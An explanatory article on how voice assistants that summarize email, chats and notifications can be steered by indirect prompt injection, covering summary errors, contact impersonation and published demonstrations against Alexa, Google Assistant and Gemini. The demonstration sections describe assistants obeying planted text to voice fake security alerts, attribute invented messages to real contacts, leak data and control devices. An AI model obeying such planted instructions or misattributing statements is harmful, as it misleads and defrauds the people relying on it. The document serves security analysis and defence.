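# Security and alignment risks of voice assistants that summarize untrusted text

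## How a voice assistant turns other people's text into speech

A voice assistant is a program that takes requests and answers them in synthetic speech. Early ones set timers, played music and could read a text message aloud word for word. Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, now let the major assistants also summarize unread email, condense a group chat, or search old messages for a particular fact. Much of what they say therefore comes from text written by other people. Some of those people may be strangers, since anyone who knows an email address can write to it and anyone can publish a web page.

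A *voice-output assistant* is any software that answers mainly in speech, whether it runs on a phone, speaker, car, headset or pair of glasses. *Untrusted text* is text that the assistant reads for its user but that someone else wrote and could have written to deceive, although most such text is honest.

Several parties have a stake in each spoken answer. The user asks and listens. The sender wrote the text. An attacker is a sender with bad intentions, or someone who has broken into an honest sender's account or web page. The assistant's maker decides how the software fetches, summarizes and reads aloud the text. A contact is a person the user knows, whose name the assistant may attach to a statement. *Contact impersonation* occurs when the assistant announces that a contact said something they did not say. The contact may have had no part in the exchange.

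### From the message to the loudspeaker

Android Auto is Google's software for running phone apps on a car's display. According to Google's *Send and receive messages*, drivers who use it can have their messages read aloud by Gemini, the company's AI assistant, or by the older Google Assistant that Gemini is replacing. They can also ask Gemini for a summary. For example, a driver might ask what messages have arrived when three are waiting in a football team's group chat. In the first, Marta writes that the match starts at four. Jonas then asks for someone to bring the first-aid kit, and Marta writes again to say that kick-off is now at five.

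The software first has to fetch the text. Google's *Extend messaging notifications to Android Auto* prescribes a format in which the chat app supplies each message with its sender, content and time of sending, plus a conversation title and a flag for group chats. The record of who wrote what is therefore intact at this point. The sender appears as a display name, which the car can speak, and the app can add a key to distinguish people with the same name. The car does not speak the key, so two senders named Marta sound the same. Earlier context is also lost, because Android Auto shows only the message history from notifications that arrived during the current session.

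The Android Developers Blog post *Group Messaging in Android Auto* (2017) acknowledged that the messaging interface could not yet match group members to their individual messages, so an app could only give the car a list of participants to read out, followed by the messages.

If the driver wants a summary, the assistant next places the messages in the language model's input. Makers use different layouts, but they all combine their standing instructions, the driver's request and the three messages into one long sequence of tokens, the short chunks of characters that a model processes. This step preserves the words but weakens the separation between fields, because "sender" and "content" were distinct slots in a data structure and are now stretches of text with labels or markers between them.

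The model then writes the summary, the stage that discards the most information. A good summary of the football team's messages might be that the match starts at five and somebody should bring the first-aid kit. Both facts are right, but the summary omits the names and the fact that the time changed, which a player who had already told a friend "four" would want to know. A poor summary could give the earlier time or attribute Marta's announcement to Jonas. *Summary fidelity* is the degree to which a summary matches the meaning of its source, without additions, distortions or misleading omissions. It can fail even without an attacker. Google warns drivers that its message summaries may contain mistakes.

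Speech synthesis turns the finished sentence into sound. It keeps the words and their order but drops anything that was only visible, such as the sender's picture, the spelling of a name, quotation marks and the address behind a link. The listener can then identify the source only from the *spoken attribution*, the words or sounds an assistant uses to indicate whose statement it is reporting. Siri, Apple's assistant, uses a simple form of spoken attribution in CarPlay, Apple's in-car system. According to Apple World Today's *How to have Siri announce messages in Apple’s CarPlay* (2026), Siri plays a tone, announces the sender's name and then reads the message. If the message is long, Siri gives only the name until the driver asks for the rest.

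Finally, the assistant listens for a reply. Android Auto transcribes what the driver says and passes the transcription to the chat app, which adds it to the right conversation. Before the reply is sent, Gemini or Google Assistant repeats it and asks the driver to confirm. This safeguard covers only outgoing messages, because the driver has no similar step for checking what the assistant says about incoming messages against the original text. The fetched messages may also stay in the model's input for the next turn, so a text that arrived with the first question can still affect the answer to the second.

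### Reading, summarizing and answering

Assistants handle other people's text in three modes, and the modes differ in who chooses the words.

When a voice assistant reads a message verbatim, the sender chooses the words. The assistant adds the sender's name, which it can take directly from the chat app's data, and a plain speech synthesizer can read the result aloud without a language model. The sender can still lie, but the listener hears the lie in the sender's own words, usually after the sender's name.

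When a model summarizes messages, it chooses the words. If the summary covers more than one person, the model also has to write the attributions, such as "Marta says." Message length can determine whether an assistant summarizes a message or reads it in full. Android Authority (2024) reported that Android Auto's first AI summaries, which Google rolled out that February, did not cover messages shorter than 40 words, which the car read in full. Google Assistant asks for permission the first time a message of more than 40 words arrives. After that, when the driver taps the button to play messages aloud, it automatically summarizes a single long message or several messages from the same sender or group. It handles conversations from different senders or apps one at a time, which at least keeps their contents separate.

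To answer a question, the model must also decide which texts are relevant. Apple (2026) gives the examples of asking Siri to find a restaurant that a friend recommended in a message, or a hotel confirmation number in an old email. The assistant searches, picks a passage and states the result. When several passages are relevant, such as a booking email, a later change to the booking and the hotel's web page, the assistant can combine them in a single spoken sentence without letting the listener hear where one source ends and another begins.

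An answer can also lead directly to an action. *Gemini is here for Android Auto* (Kim, 2025) suggests that a driver ask Gemini to find tonight's hotel address in the inbox and navigate there. The assistant has to pick the right email from an inbox that strangers can write to, and the car then gives directions to the address it found.

### Writing first or speaking directly

The stages above assume a cascade, a chain of separate programs in which speech recognition turns the user's voice into text, a language model writes an answer, and a synthesizer speaks it. This design helps security because the complete answer exists as text before any of it is spoken. The assistant's maker can log that text, filter it, insert the sender's name from the original data, or have quoted passages spoken in a different voice.

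Other systems use a model that produces speech directly. The model takes in sound, often together with text, and generates codes that a decoder turns into audio. Such a model can respond faster and can pick up a speaker's tone, which a transcript loses. Many of these systems also produce a written version of the speech, but a filter that checks only the text can miss a problem in the audio if the two differ. The model also generates emphasis, hesitation and warmth, so untrusted text could in principle influence how a sentence sounds as well as what it contains. Both designs have the same weakness at the point where the email or message enters the model's input.

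### When a text contains instructions

A language model produces its answer by continuing the whole sequence it is given. Developers mark parts of that sequence with special tokens or labels and train the model to treat some parts as instructions and others as material to work on. The model learns this distinction statistically, as it learns everything else, and nothing in its design enforces it. A programmer querying a database can send the command and the data through separate channels, so the database never runs a customer's surname as a command. A language model receives both through one channel, and a sentence in an email that is phrased as an instruction resembles the sentences the model was trained to follow.

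In *indirect prompt injection*, someone exploits this weakness by planting instructions in untrusted text, which a language model then follows as if its user had given them. The *planted text* is the part that the attacker wrote to steer the assistant. In a harmless example, a gardening club's newsletter lists meeting dates, followed by a sentence asking any AI that summarizes the newsletter to finish with a fact about penguins. When a member asks for a summary, an assistant that treats the newsletter only as material to summarize gives the dates and perhaps mentions the odd request. An assistant that follows the planted text gives the dates and then adds that emperor penguins can dive for more than twenty minutes. The member hears this unrequested fact in the same voice as the dates. Security researchers have demonstrated harmful versions of this attack on assistants in everyday use.

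A planted falsehood differs from an injected instruction. If the newsletter deliberately gives the wrong date for the annual meeting, a faithful summary will repeat it, even though the model followed only its user's instructions. Defences against injection do not prevent this. The risk depends on whether the listener learns who made the claim.

Google acknowledges the risk of prompt injection in *How Gemini Apps help protect users from malicious content & prompt injection*, which defines it broadly as an attempt to draw an unintended or harmful response from an AI tool. The definition includes cases where an attacker shares content that the user then unwittingly brings into a request. When Gemini detects something suspicious, it may show a warning, leave out the suspicious part, or use none of the content. Google describes the same behavior for Gemini in Gmail, where a request to summarize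 several emails may get no answer because one of them is malicious. Leaving out the suspicious part creates its own problem in speech, because a summary with a gap sounds just as complete as one without.

Chu (2026), in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, reviewed 116 papers and concluded that every surveyed attack on the layer where AI agents use tools has one root cause, "principal trust inversion". In security, a principal is a party on whose authority a system acts. Chu sorted the papers without a second reader to check the categories, so the claim that every attack shares this cause deserves some caution. The diagnosis does fit the gardening newsletter, because the member's assistant obeys the newsletter's author, who has no authority over it.

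### The products at the end of 2026

On phones, the largest change of the year was Siri AI, Apple's rebuilt assistant. It draws on a user's messages, emails and photos as well as the web, and it also works on the Apple Watch, CarPlay and AirPods. Engadget's *iOS 27 with Siri AI will be available on September 14* (2026) gives its public release date. By November Apple was still rolling it out, in English only, and was withholding it from iPhones, iPads and watches in the European Union.

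Apple's *Announce Notifications with Siri on AirPods or Beats* describes an older feature that lets Siri read incoming notifications aloud, without a request, to someone wearing compatible headphones. If an app classes a notification as time sensitive or as a direct message, Siri plays a tone and starts reading. Siri does this only while the phone is locked and its screen is dark, so the user hears the notification when they are not looking at the original text.

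Microsoft's Outlook app for phones can summarize a user's inbox aloud. In this preview feature, described in Microsoft's *Catch up on your Inbox with Copilot voice in Outlook*, users can interrupt to ask about an email, and can flag, archive or delete it by voice. A user can thus delete an email after hearing only a summary of it. Microsoft's roadmap entry, *Outlook* (2025), listed the feature as "rolling out" in April 2026. WhatsApp's summaries, described in *Catch up on conversations with Private Message Summaries*, instead appear on screen in a chat, as a preview before the user reads the unread messages.

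Gemini began rolling out to cars through Android Auto in November 2025, in 45 languages. More than 250 million cars support Android Auto, according to Kim, though the number using Gemini may be smaller. Drivers can ask for summaries of their messages and unread Gmail. Gizchina's *Apple CarPlay Gets Video Streaming and Smarter Siri in iOS 27* describes an Apple demonstration in which a driver using CarPlay asked which hiking trail a friend had suggested and heard the answer. Apple has also opened CarPlay to other companies' chatbots. ChatGPT was the first major one to arrive, in spring 2026, and 9to5Mac (2026) describes its CarPlay mode as voice-only.

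Smart speakers use text that people choose to share with them. Users of Alexa+, Amazon's AI assistant, can forward emails, files and web pages to it. Amazon suggests forwarding messages from a child's school, then asking Alexa whether to bring anything to the fundraiser. According to Amazon's *About Share with Alexa+*, Alexa recognizes emails that come from addresses in the user's profile. This identifies who forwarded an email, but not who wrote it. Alexa consults the shared material whenever anyone asks a question on the user's devices, so the listener may be a family member who never saw the email. It also searches the material for events and reminders, which users can let it add to their calendar automatically.

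Glasses go furthest in removing the screen. Meta's *How to set up message announcement and readout on AI glasses* describes how its models can announce and read out messages from Messenger, WhatsApp, Instagram and the phone itself. When told to summarize, they also condense whatever text is in front of the wearer, such as a long email, according to Meta's *A guide to using voice commands on AI glasses*. Meta's *AI glasses release notes* (2026) list email reading from mid-May, in English, in the United States and Canada. Meta has also announced summaries of WhatsApp chats for its early-access programme. UploadVR's *Meta Glasses Getting Nutrition Tracking, WhatsApp Summaries, Display Recording & More* (2026) quotes a sample question, "What did Jamie suggest for dinner?" A wrong answer would misreport what Jamie said.

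Google and Samsung opened preorders for their smart glasses on November 12, 2026. Shaik (2026), in *Samsung's Intelligent Eyewear glasses go on pre-order today in Korea and US*, counts 30 styles, and Bonggolto (2026), in *Google and Samsung's smart glasses are here, and they're cheaper than Meta's*, names the eyewear brands Gentle Monster and Warby Parker as the designers. Google had decided to launch audio glasses first and models with a display later. Izadi (2026), in *Intelligent eyewear is coming this fall*, says that, among other uses, wearers of the audio version can have Gemini summarize missed messages while their phone stays in their pocket.

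## What a listener can no longer check

Someone who hears a summary through glasses or headphones could still check it against the original messages on their phone. Until they do, they have only their memory of what they heard. How much they lose depends on which features of a written message carry over into speech.

### The same message on a screen and in the ear

A listener cannot reread speech. *Grounding in Communication* (Clark and Brennan, 1991) compares seven media, from face-to-face conversation to letters, by the constraints each puts on two people trying to understand each other. One of these is reviewability, meaning that the recipient can go back over a message. Letters and email have it, but phone calls do not because speech fades quickly. Answering machines have it because they record speech, and a voice assistant could likewise store and replay its last answer. But if the assistant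 passes the request "repeat that" to a language model, the model may write a sentence that differs from the first.

Clark and Brennan report that callers to British directory enquiries repeated the number back to the operator more than 70% of the time, which gave the operator a chance to correct mistakes. A driver can also repeat a detail to a voice assistant, which can confirm that the driver heard it correctly. This doesn't help if the model made the error when it wrote the summary.

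On a screen, an email shows the sender's name and, usually after a tap, the address. A voice assistant normally reads out only the name, and names with different spellings can sound identical, as "Jon Clarke" and "John Clark" do. Phone callers have the same problem, and one man in Clark and Brennan's examples explains that his surname is "Persian like the carpet". An assistant could spell out a name or an address, but the listener would need a reason to ask. Links are harder to check, since few people would sit through a long web address spoken character by character. The listener therefore cannot judge where a link leads, although listening also removes the risk of tapping it by accident.

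Quotation marks are a harder case, because researchers disagree about how well the voice can replace them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they have "no obvious correlates" in spoken language. Schlechtweg and Härtl, in *Do We Pronounce Quotation?*, found that speakers do pronounce them, mainly by lengthening. For *Prosodic correlates of subclausal quotation marks* (2008), Kasimir had eight German speakers read short texts aloud with and without quotation marks around a phrase. Four listeners then matched pairs of recordings to the written versions and were right 67% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The recordings did contain a cue, but people who were not listening for it did not pick it up. When six people typed out what they heard in some of the best-matched recordings, they marked the phrase as a quotation in 3 of the 18 cases where the original had quotation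 marks and in 3 of the 18 where it did not.

A speech synthesizer could exaggerate the vocal cues that mark a quotation. Sturman (2022), in *Subclausal Quotation Intonation*, recorded sentences with three features that American English speakers use around a quoted phrase: a break before it, a reset of the pitch range, and a phrase boundary after it. After two practice sentences, 91 students judged whether the speaker had made a gesture, which stood in for air quotes. They answered yes in 84.7% of trials with all three features and no in 83.7% of trials with none. Listeners who know what to expect can therefore probably recognize a well-marked quotation, but they could not tell from these cues whose words they are hearing.

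Without such a mark, listeners take speech to be the current speaker's own, as Klewitz and Couper-Kuhlen (1999) note in *QUOTE*. In their recordings of English conversation, changes of pitch, loudness or rhythm mostly fell near the edges of a quotation rather than exactly on them. Suppose the assistant from the football example says, "Marta says the match starts at five and somebody should bring the first-aid kit." The listener cannot tell whether the second half is Marta's request, someone else's or the assistant's own suggestion. The sentence would be just as ambiguous in print, but on a screen each message sits in its own box with a name and a time, and the reader can compare the summary with the messages below it. A listener has to remember the summary while the originals play one after the other.

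Listeners who have to remember a summary have less attention left for checking it. Shneiderman (2000) argued in *The Limits of Speech Recognition* that speaking and listening use the same short-term and working memory as problem solving, whereas walking and routine driving mostly do not. On this view, drivers can think through a problem more easily while driving in silence than while listening to an assistant. Part of the evidence was a 1993 experiment in which 16 people used voice commands in a word processor. The commands made most tasks 12 to 30% faster. But when users had to memorize mathematical symbols, speak a command and then retype the symbols, they had more difficulty than people using a mouse and kept scrolling back to look. The experiment supports the point about spoken summaries only indirectly, because it tested speaking rather than listening. Its participants could also look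 back at a screen, which someone hearing a summary may not be able to do.

### Insertion, omission and misattribution

In computer security, integrity means that information reaches its recipient without unauthorized or accidental changes. A summary has to change its source, so this section covers only changes that mislead. An *insertion* is a statement that appears in no source, such as "Thursday's training is off" when nobody in the football chat mentioned training. An *omission* is a missing warning or condition that affects how the user should take the rest. A *misattribution* credits a statement to the wrong person, as when the assistant says that Marta's news about kick-off came from Jonas. A wrong figure is both an omission and an insertion, since the assistant drops the true number and supplies a false one.

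Of the three errors, omission is the hardest to hear, because nothing in the spoken sentence marks the gap. A careful listener can also miss a misattribution, because the statement itself may be true and sound sensible. If a sender lies and the assistant repeats the lie under the sender's name, the assistant has made none of these errors.

If an assistant mistakenly attributes Marta's message to Jonas, that already amounts to contact impersonation. It is more dangerous when the assistant inserts a statement that appears in nobody's message to the user and attributes it to someone the user trusts. An attacker may have planted the words in text meant for the assistant to act on, but the trusted contact never sent them.

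The sociologist Erving Goffman distinguished three roles that help explain why this works, and Klewitz and Couper-Kuhlen use them in their analysis. The animator produces the sound, the author chooses the words, and the principal is the person whose position the words express. When Marta phones, she is all three. When an assistant reads her message aloud, the assistant becomes the animator, while Marta is still the author and the principal. When the assistant summarizes her message, it becomes the author too. Marta is then only the principal, and the listener knows that only because the assistant said her name.

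A voice assistant reads every message in its own voice, so the user can't tell by listening whether a message came from the person it names. An attacker who works through the assistant needs only a false name, while an impostor on the phone also has to imitate the person's voice. SafeBreach's *Gemini's Secret Affair* (2026) describes a demonstration in which Gemini announced a false message under a real contact's name.

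### Three notifications and one sentence

A user who manages a small company's accounts is driving to work when three notifications arrive. The bank's app reports a card payment of 84 euros to a hotel and advises the customer to open the app if they do not recognize it. The user's manager, Ines, writes that a supplier's invoice is approved, but that the user should wait for her call before paying it. Someone writes from an unknown number that the supplier has moved to a new bank account.

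The user asks what messages have come in, and the assistant answers, "Your bank reports a hotel payment of 84 euros, and Ines says the supplier's invoice is approved, goes to a new account and is due today."

This ten-second sentence contains all three failures. The assistant inserted the deadline, since nobody wrote that the invoice is due today. It omitted both the bank's advice and Ines's condition about the call. It also misattributed the news about the account to Ines, which makes this a case of contact impersonation. The driver would hear the same sentence whether the unknown sender was a fraudster who planted instructions for the assistant or the model simply muddled three short texts.

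| What the user might check | With the notifications on screen | After the spoken sentence |
|---|---|---|
| How many people wrote | Three separate boxes | Apparently two, the bank and Ines |
| Who mentioned the new account | An unfamiliar number above the text | Ines, according to the assistant |
| Whether that sender has written before | Earlier messages in the same thread | No sign that this sender exists |
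| What Ines asked for | Her own words, including the condition | The assistant's version, without it |
| Whether anyone set a deadline | A quick look through three short texts | Nothing to compare the deadline with |
| Whether the bank's notice came from its app | The app's name and icon | Only the words "your bank" |
| Whether the request makes sense | The user's knowledge of Ines and the supplier | The same knowledge |

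The screen shows the unfamiliar number next to the claim about the account, where the user has a fair chance of noticing it. A fraudster can fake a sender's name there too, and a hurried reader may skip the line that matters.

The driver can still ask who mentioned the new account, or have the assistant read Ines's message in full, and either might expose the error. The full reading is the better check because its words come from the stored message, while a question goes back to the model that wrote the faulty summary. Both checks depend on the driver becoming suspicious, and they have little reason to be, because Ines and the invoice are real and suppliers do change banks. The strongest check is to speak to Ines, which bypasses the assistant and is what her message had asked the driver to wait for.

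### What a spoken "yes" agrees to

Suppose the assistant can also make payments. It ends its summary with "Shall I pay it now?", the microphone opens, and the driver says yes. SafeBreach notes that in conversation, Gemini already opens the microphone automatically after asking a question.

When the driver says "yes", they are agreeing to the question as they understand it, and that understanding comes only from what they have just heard. They believe they are paying an approved invoice as Ines wishes, but the software treats the answer as permission to send money to an account whose details came from an unknown number. The confirmation step has worked as designed, even though the driver has not agreed to that payment.

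Spoken confirmation is much better at catching errors in a driver's own dictated reply than in a message somebody else wrote. When Gemini repeats the reply before sending it, the driver knows what they meant to say and can notice a word that the software misheard. They don't have that knowledge of somebody else's message. Schmandt describes an older telephone service that gave people more evidence. It handled collect calls, in which the recipient pays. A computer recorded the caller saying their name, played the recording to the recipient and asked whether they would accept the charges. The recipient answered only yes or no, but heard the caller's voice first.

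Amazon's "voice-forward consent" lets third-party Alexa apps, called skills, request personal data during a conversation. The skill gives the reason for the request, Alexa reads out the permissions, and the user answers "I approve" or "no". Seymour, Coté and Such (2022), in *Can you meaningfully consent in eight seconds?*, examined the process against Amazon's documentation and established principles of informed consent. By default, Alexa asks again after eight seconds of silence, which pressures users to answer. Amazon's sample exchange takes around twenty seconds but leaves out who developed the skill. Alexa and the skill also sound the same, so a skill could imitate the whole consent dialogue without the user hearing any difference.

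The time limit adds to the pressure people already feel to answer quickly in conversation. Clark and Brennan point out that people read meaning into even brief pauses, so a speaker who stops to think may seem to have dropped out. If the same request for permission came by email, the user could wait until the evening to answer it.

Some evidence suggests that users do not distinguish the sources behind one voice. In *Alexa, Who Am I Speaking To?*, Major, Huang and colleagues (2019) surveyed 237 students and online workers, 62.4% of whom believed that Amazon programs everything Alexa says. The researchers then explained that other companies also write skills and played a series of recordings, including a Wi-Fi fault message they had invented. Even so, 88.6% of participants took the fault message for a real system message, as did 92.7% of frequent, long-standing owners. Some claimed to have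 heard it before. No group saw the same messages on a screen, so the survey cannot show how much of the confusion came from speech. Amazon has also rebuilt Alexa since the recordings were made.

Seymour, Coté and Such (2023), in *Legal Obligation and Ethical Best Practice*, asked eight experts to rate 41 possible requirements for spoken consent. Seven received very high ratings for relevance, feasibility and usability. Two of these were that consent should sound clearly distinct from a skill's own speech, for example through a different voice, and that it should take a clear affirmative statement. Both would help with skills that imitate Alexa, but not with the driver's problem, since the driver knows the assistant is asking and is mistaken about the facts behind the question.

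### The time it takes to hear the originals

The three notifications are short enough for the assistant to read them all aloud in well under a minute. At 150 words a minute, it would need four minutes to read 600 words of email, but only 24 seconds to read a 60-word summary. People ask for the summary because it saves them 3 minutes and 36 seconds. A listener who then asks for the originals listens for 4 minutes and 24 seconds in total, longer than if they had never requested a summary. Faster speech shortens both, but the originals still take ten times as long as the summary.

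How much of the emails a listener has to hear depends on what they want to check. They can confirm that a statement is in the emails as soon as they hear it, which takes two minutes on average if it is equally likely to be anywhere. To establish that the assistant inserted a statement, they have to listen for the full four minutes, because it might still come up in the last line. An omission can also be anywhere, and the listener does not know what to listen for. A reader can skim the same 600 words, jump to a name or search for an amount.

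### Which losses come from speech

Ines's message can reach the user in four ways. If it appears on the screen, the user can read all of it. If the assistant reads it aloud word for word, the user hears the instruction to wait for a call but can't see the layout or reread the message. A written summary may omit that instruction, but the user can tap to open the full message. A spoken summary may omit it too, and the listener is less likely to notice.

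Insertion, omission and misattribution are failures of summarizing, and they occur in written summaries too. Speech makes them harder to catch because the words disappear as they are spoken, arrive at a fixed pace and take up the attention a listener would need to check them. Some of the other losses depend on how the maker designs the assistant. A synthesizer can mark quotations, and an assistant can name the sender before every statement or use a second voice for quoted text, though Seymour and colleagues warn in their 2022 paper that people might mistake a second voice for a second assistant.

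The argument is also weaker when a screen is within reach. SafeBreach acknowledges that people holding their phone can look at their notifications, and infers that they mostly ask Gemini to read them aloud when they aren't holding it, for example while driving. This is plausible, but no usage figures support it. If it is right, the people most likely to hear a spoken summary are also the least able to check it. For someone using a shared smart speaker, the phone with the notifications may belong to someone else in the household.

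Some assistants display a transcript. Gemini's replies also appear on the phone's screen, and some Alexa devices can show prompts as cards. A transcript lets the user see the spelling and punctuation and reread the text, but it covers only the assistant's answer. The transcript of the sentence about the invoice would therefore still name Ines as the source of the new account.

Written answers often omit their sources too. In *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, Biswas and Lin (2026) analysed public collections of chatbot conversations, including 368,644 exchanges in which a user replied to a claim or recommendation that could be checked. The chatbot's answer appealed to research, experts or some other authority in 31.9% of these exchanges, but included an explicit web address in only 1.33%. The word-matching method overcounted such appeals. In a small manual check, about two thirds were genuine,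 which would lower the share to about 21%. Users asked for support or disputed the answer in 28.7% of the exchanges, and in the rest they carried on without visible objection. Some of them may have checked elsewhere, which the records would not show because they do not include clicks on sources.

Many readers, then, have no source to open, and many don't question the answer they read. Compared with these readers rather than with an ideal reader, a listener is at less of a disadvantage than the table suggests. But some disadvantage remains. In an experiment that Utz reports in *Hearing or Reading*, people noticed contradictions and misinformation less often when they heard them than when they read them.

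## Security researchers' demonstrations on deployed assistants

Researchers have made assistants in everyday use announce false statements under names listeners had reason to trust. The first demonstrations used apps rather than messages and took place before these assistants used language models.

### Voice apps that posed as the assistant

Amazon and Google both let other developers publish voice apps for their smart speakers. In *Understanding and Mitigating the Security Risks of Voice-Controlled Third-Party Skills*, Zhang, Mi and colleagues (2018) investigated whether such an app could impersonate the assistant, an attack they called voice masquerading. A malicious app might pretend to close or to hand the conversation to another app, then keep talking as if it were the assistant or the other app. The survey *Security and Privacy Problems in Voice Assistant Applications* (2023) dates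 the published version to 2019.

Zhang and colleagues surveyed 156 owners of Amazon Echo and Google Home speakers. To tell whether an app had ended, 78% relied mainly on a spoken "goodbye" or silence rather than on the speaker's light. About half had tried to change the volume by voice while an app was running, as if the assistant were listening alongside the app.

When Zhang and colleagues studied Google Assistant, it already had a form of spoken attribution. It announced each app by name, played one short sound when the app started and another when it ended, and spoke with a distinctive accent. The researchers imitated the announcement from inside an app, and participants did not detect the imitation. Spoken attribution therefore works only if the assistant's maker controls who can produce it.

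The researchers also published four harmless apps on Amazon's market, with names similar to that of a popular sleep-sounds app. In one month, more than 2,699 people opened them and gave 21,308 commands. Some commands made sense only for the popular app, and others were attempts to stop the app or switch to a different one. The apps avoided collecting private information, so the test could not show whether people would have disclosed any. The test did observe ordinary customers in everyday use, whereas the reports on the later Gemini demonstrations mention no such users.

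*Smart Spies* (2019) describes deceptive voice apps that SRLabs, a Berlin security company, built as a demonstration. SRLabs got eight apps into Amazon's and Google's stores disguised as horoscopes and random-number generators, according to Naked Security's *Alexa and Google Home phishing apps demonstrated by researchers* (2019). The stores' reviewers had approved harmless versions. Some of the apps appeared to close, then announced a security update for the smart speaker and asked for the user's password. Others said goodbye but kept transmitting nearby speech.

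Amazon and Google removed the apps. Amazon said that newly submitted skills could no longer carry out these attacks, and Google began reviewing all third-party apps, as AppleInsider reported. SRLabs tested again in December 2019, about six weeks after publishing its findings, and found the attacks still possible. Both companies have since introduced new assistants, so that result is now mainly of historical interest.

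This kind of deception required the attacker to get an app approved and the victim to open it. Once assistants began summarizing people's mail, sending the victim an email could be enough.

### A false security alert in an email summary

*Phishing For Gemini* (Figueroa, 2025) disclosed a flaw that a researcher had submitted to 0DIN, Mozilla's bug bounty programme for generative AI. The attack required the recipient to open an email in Gmail and ask Gemini to summarize it. The email contained text that Gemini would receive but the recipient could not see, and it had no links or attachments.

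Gemini summarized the email and then added a warning, apparently from Google, that someone had compromised the user's Gmail password. The warning gave a phone number to call. Google had issued no such warning, so this was both an insertion and a misattribution.

The summary appeared on a screen, and Figueroa reports no spoken version. The screen helps less here than in the supplier's invoice example. The warning was missing from the visible email, but a careful reader who compared the two would not expect to find it there, because it seemed to come from Google and not from the sender. A listener who heard the summary and the email in one voice would be in much the same position. Figueroa advises makers to visually separate text written by the model from quoted material. A product without a screen would have to do this by sound.

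According to Tom's Guide, a Google spokesperson first said that the company was introducing some defences and would soon deploy others, and that it had no evidence of anyone using the attack. A few days later, Google said it had updated its models to recognize such instructions and to block phishing links, according to Android Authority's *Beware! Research shows Gmail's AI email summaries can be hacked* (2025). Blocking links would not have stopped this alert, which gave a phone number.

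Figueroa notes that researchers had reported similar attacks on Gemini in 2024 and that this one still worked on July 10, 2025, despite the defences Google had published since. He rates the social impact as moderate, because an attacker could send the email in bulk but each victim would still have to act on the alert. He gives one worked example and no success rate. Google's own account is the only evidence of whether its update fully fixed the problem.

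### Fourteen scenarios and their risk scores

A false alert can do harm only if someone believes it, but *Invitation Is All You Need!* (Nassi, Cohen and Yair, 2025) showed that planted text could also make Gemini take actions. Ben Nassi and Stav Cohen are university researchers in Israel, and Or Yair works for the security company SafeBreach. They attacked Gemini's web and mobile apps and the Gemini-powered version of Google Assistant, using only their own accounts.

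The attacker had to know the victim's email address and send an email, a calendar invitation or a shared document. The victim then had to ask the assistant something routine, such as what meetings were coming up. Users can set their calendars to show invitations only from senders they know, but the researchers expected most people to keep the default. They also pointed out that the attacker might be someone the victim knows, such as a spouse, boss or colleague, whose invitations would appear even under the stricter setting.

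In the experiment closest to spoken summaries, a user asked Google Assistant about upcoming meetings, and it read aloud offensive text that the sender of an invitation had planted. In other experiments, Gemini recommended an investment, deleted a calendar event, switched on a boiler, opened a connected window or started a Zoom call that streamed the user's video. It also sent meeting titles and an email's subject line to a website outside the user's control.

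The authors count fourteen scenarios but describe experiments for only eleven. For the other three, they infer from the investment example that phishing would work, rely on an earlier blog post for disinformation, and describe a self-spreading email worm as something an attacker could build.

They then rated the risk of each scenario with a method adapted from a security standard for cars. An attack's impact is the worst of its ratings for financial loss, disruption, safety and privacy. Its likelihood is the average of six scores from 0 to 3. These cover the equipment, expertise, opportunity, knowledge and preparation time that the attacker needs, and how much the victim has to do. An average of 2.4 or more makes an attack "very likely".

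For most of the scenarios, a computing graduate with a laptop and the victim's email address could prepare the attack in less than a day and try it at any time. Under the paper's definitions, these attacks score 3 for equipment, opportunity and preparation time, and 2 for expertise, knowledge and the victim's part, an average of 2.5.

| What happens to the user | Estimated risk when tested | Estimated risk with the authors' proposed safeguards |
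|---|---|---|
| Video streamed through Zoom, windows opened, emails leaked, or a worm spread by email | Critical | Medium |
| Meeting details leaked, or phishing | Very high | Medium |
| Offensive speech, boiler or lights switched on, or location revealed | High | Low |
| Spam, calendar events deleted, or a file downloaded | Medium | Very low |
| Disinformation | Low | Very low |

The abstract says that 73% of the threats rate as high to critical. The authors' own list contains ten of fourteen, which is 71%.

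The right-hand column shows the estimated risk that would remain if a maker adopted the safeguards that Nassi and colleagues propose, including stricter separation between the parts of the assistant and a request for confirmation before it acts on outside material. It does not show the results of a test of Google's fixes. Nassi and colleagues assumed that, with the safeguards in place, an attacker would need doctoral-level skill in AI, a cluster of specialized processors, detailed knowledge of the safeguards and several months of work.

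Under those assumptions, the six scores average 1.17, just below the 1.2 threshold for a "moderately likely" attack. If the attacker needed weeks instead of months, the average would be 1.33, and all six risks now rated medium would be rated high. The improvement in the table therefore depends heavily on a guess about how much work a future attacker would need to do.

The method also gives little weight to false statements. It lists exposure to disinformation as an example of a minor effect on mental health, and it scores what a person might do as a result only for phishing. A false statement that a meeting has moved would therefore score very low, even if the listener drove to the wrong town because of it.

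The researchers reported their findings on February 22, 2025, and Google asked for 90 days to develop its defences. In a June 26 statement, the company said that it had strengthened its checks on links and its detection of planted instructions, and that it now asked users to confirm more kinds of sensitive action. It said it had also rerun the original attacks with many variations and found that the defences held, though the statement includes no figures. Google called the techniques "theoretical", but the researchers had filmed them working on its live products.

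### Messages that no contact had sent

Yair examined Gemini again after these fixes, and on June 3, 2026, SafeBreach published his account of a new way to attack it through notifications on an Android phone.

Gemini on Android has a feature called Utilities that can read out a user's notifications and reply to them. The Hacker News (2026) notes that the feature does not exist on iPhones or the web, which confined the attack to Android. The attacker had to make a notification appear on the phone, for instance by sending a message through WhatsApp, Slack, Signal, Instagram, Messenger or SMS. The victim only had to let Gemini access notifications and then ask it to read them, without installing anything or tapping a link.

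In one of SafeBreach's demonstrations, the attacker knew the name of the victim's manager. Gemini announced a fake WhatsApp message from the manager asking the victim to upload research documents to a Google Drive folder. An attacker who controlled the folder would receive the documents, and the victim would believe they were following their manager's instructions.

In a second demonstration, the attacker did not know the name of anyone the victim knew. Gemini attributed the false message to a real person whose notification was already waiting on the phone. Impostors normally have to find out whom their victim trusts, but Yair concludes that an attacker using this method could send the same planted text to millions of people without researching any of them.

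This convenience would leave such an attacker with less control over the result. The name might belong to a manager, but it could just as easily belong to a dentist or a cousin who never discusses work, and a request for research documents would sound odd from either of those two. A vaguer request would suit more senders but might achieve less.

Gemini could make the false announcements without using any other app or device. Much of Google's earlier work had gone into stopping planted text from triggering actions, but speaking a false sentence is not an action in that sense, so Gemini had no reason to ask for confirmation first. The new rules about actions therefore did least to prevent the simplest of Yair's attacks, and the listener's own doubts were the last protection.

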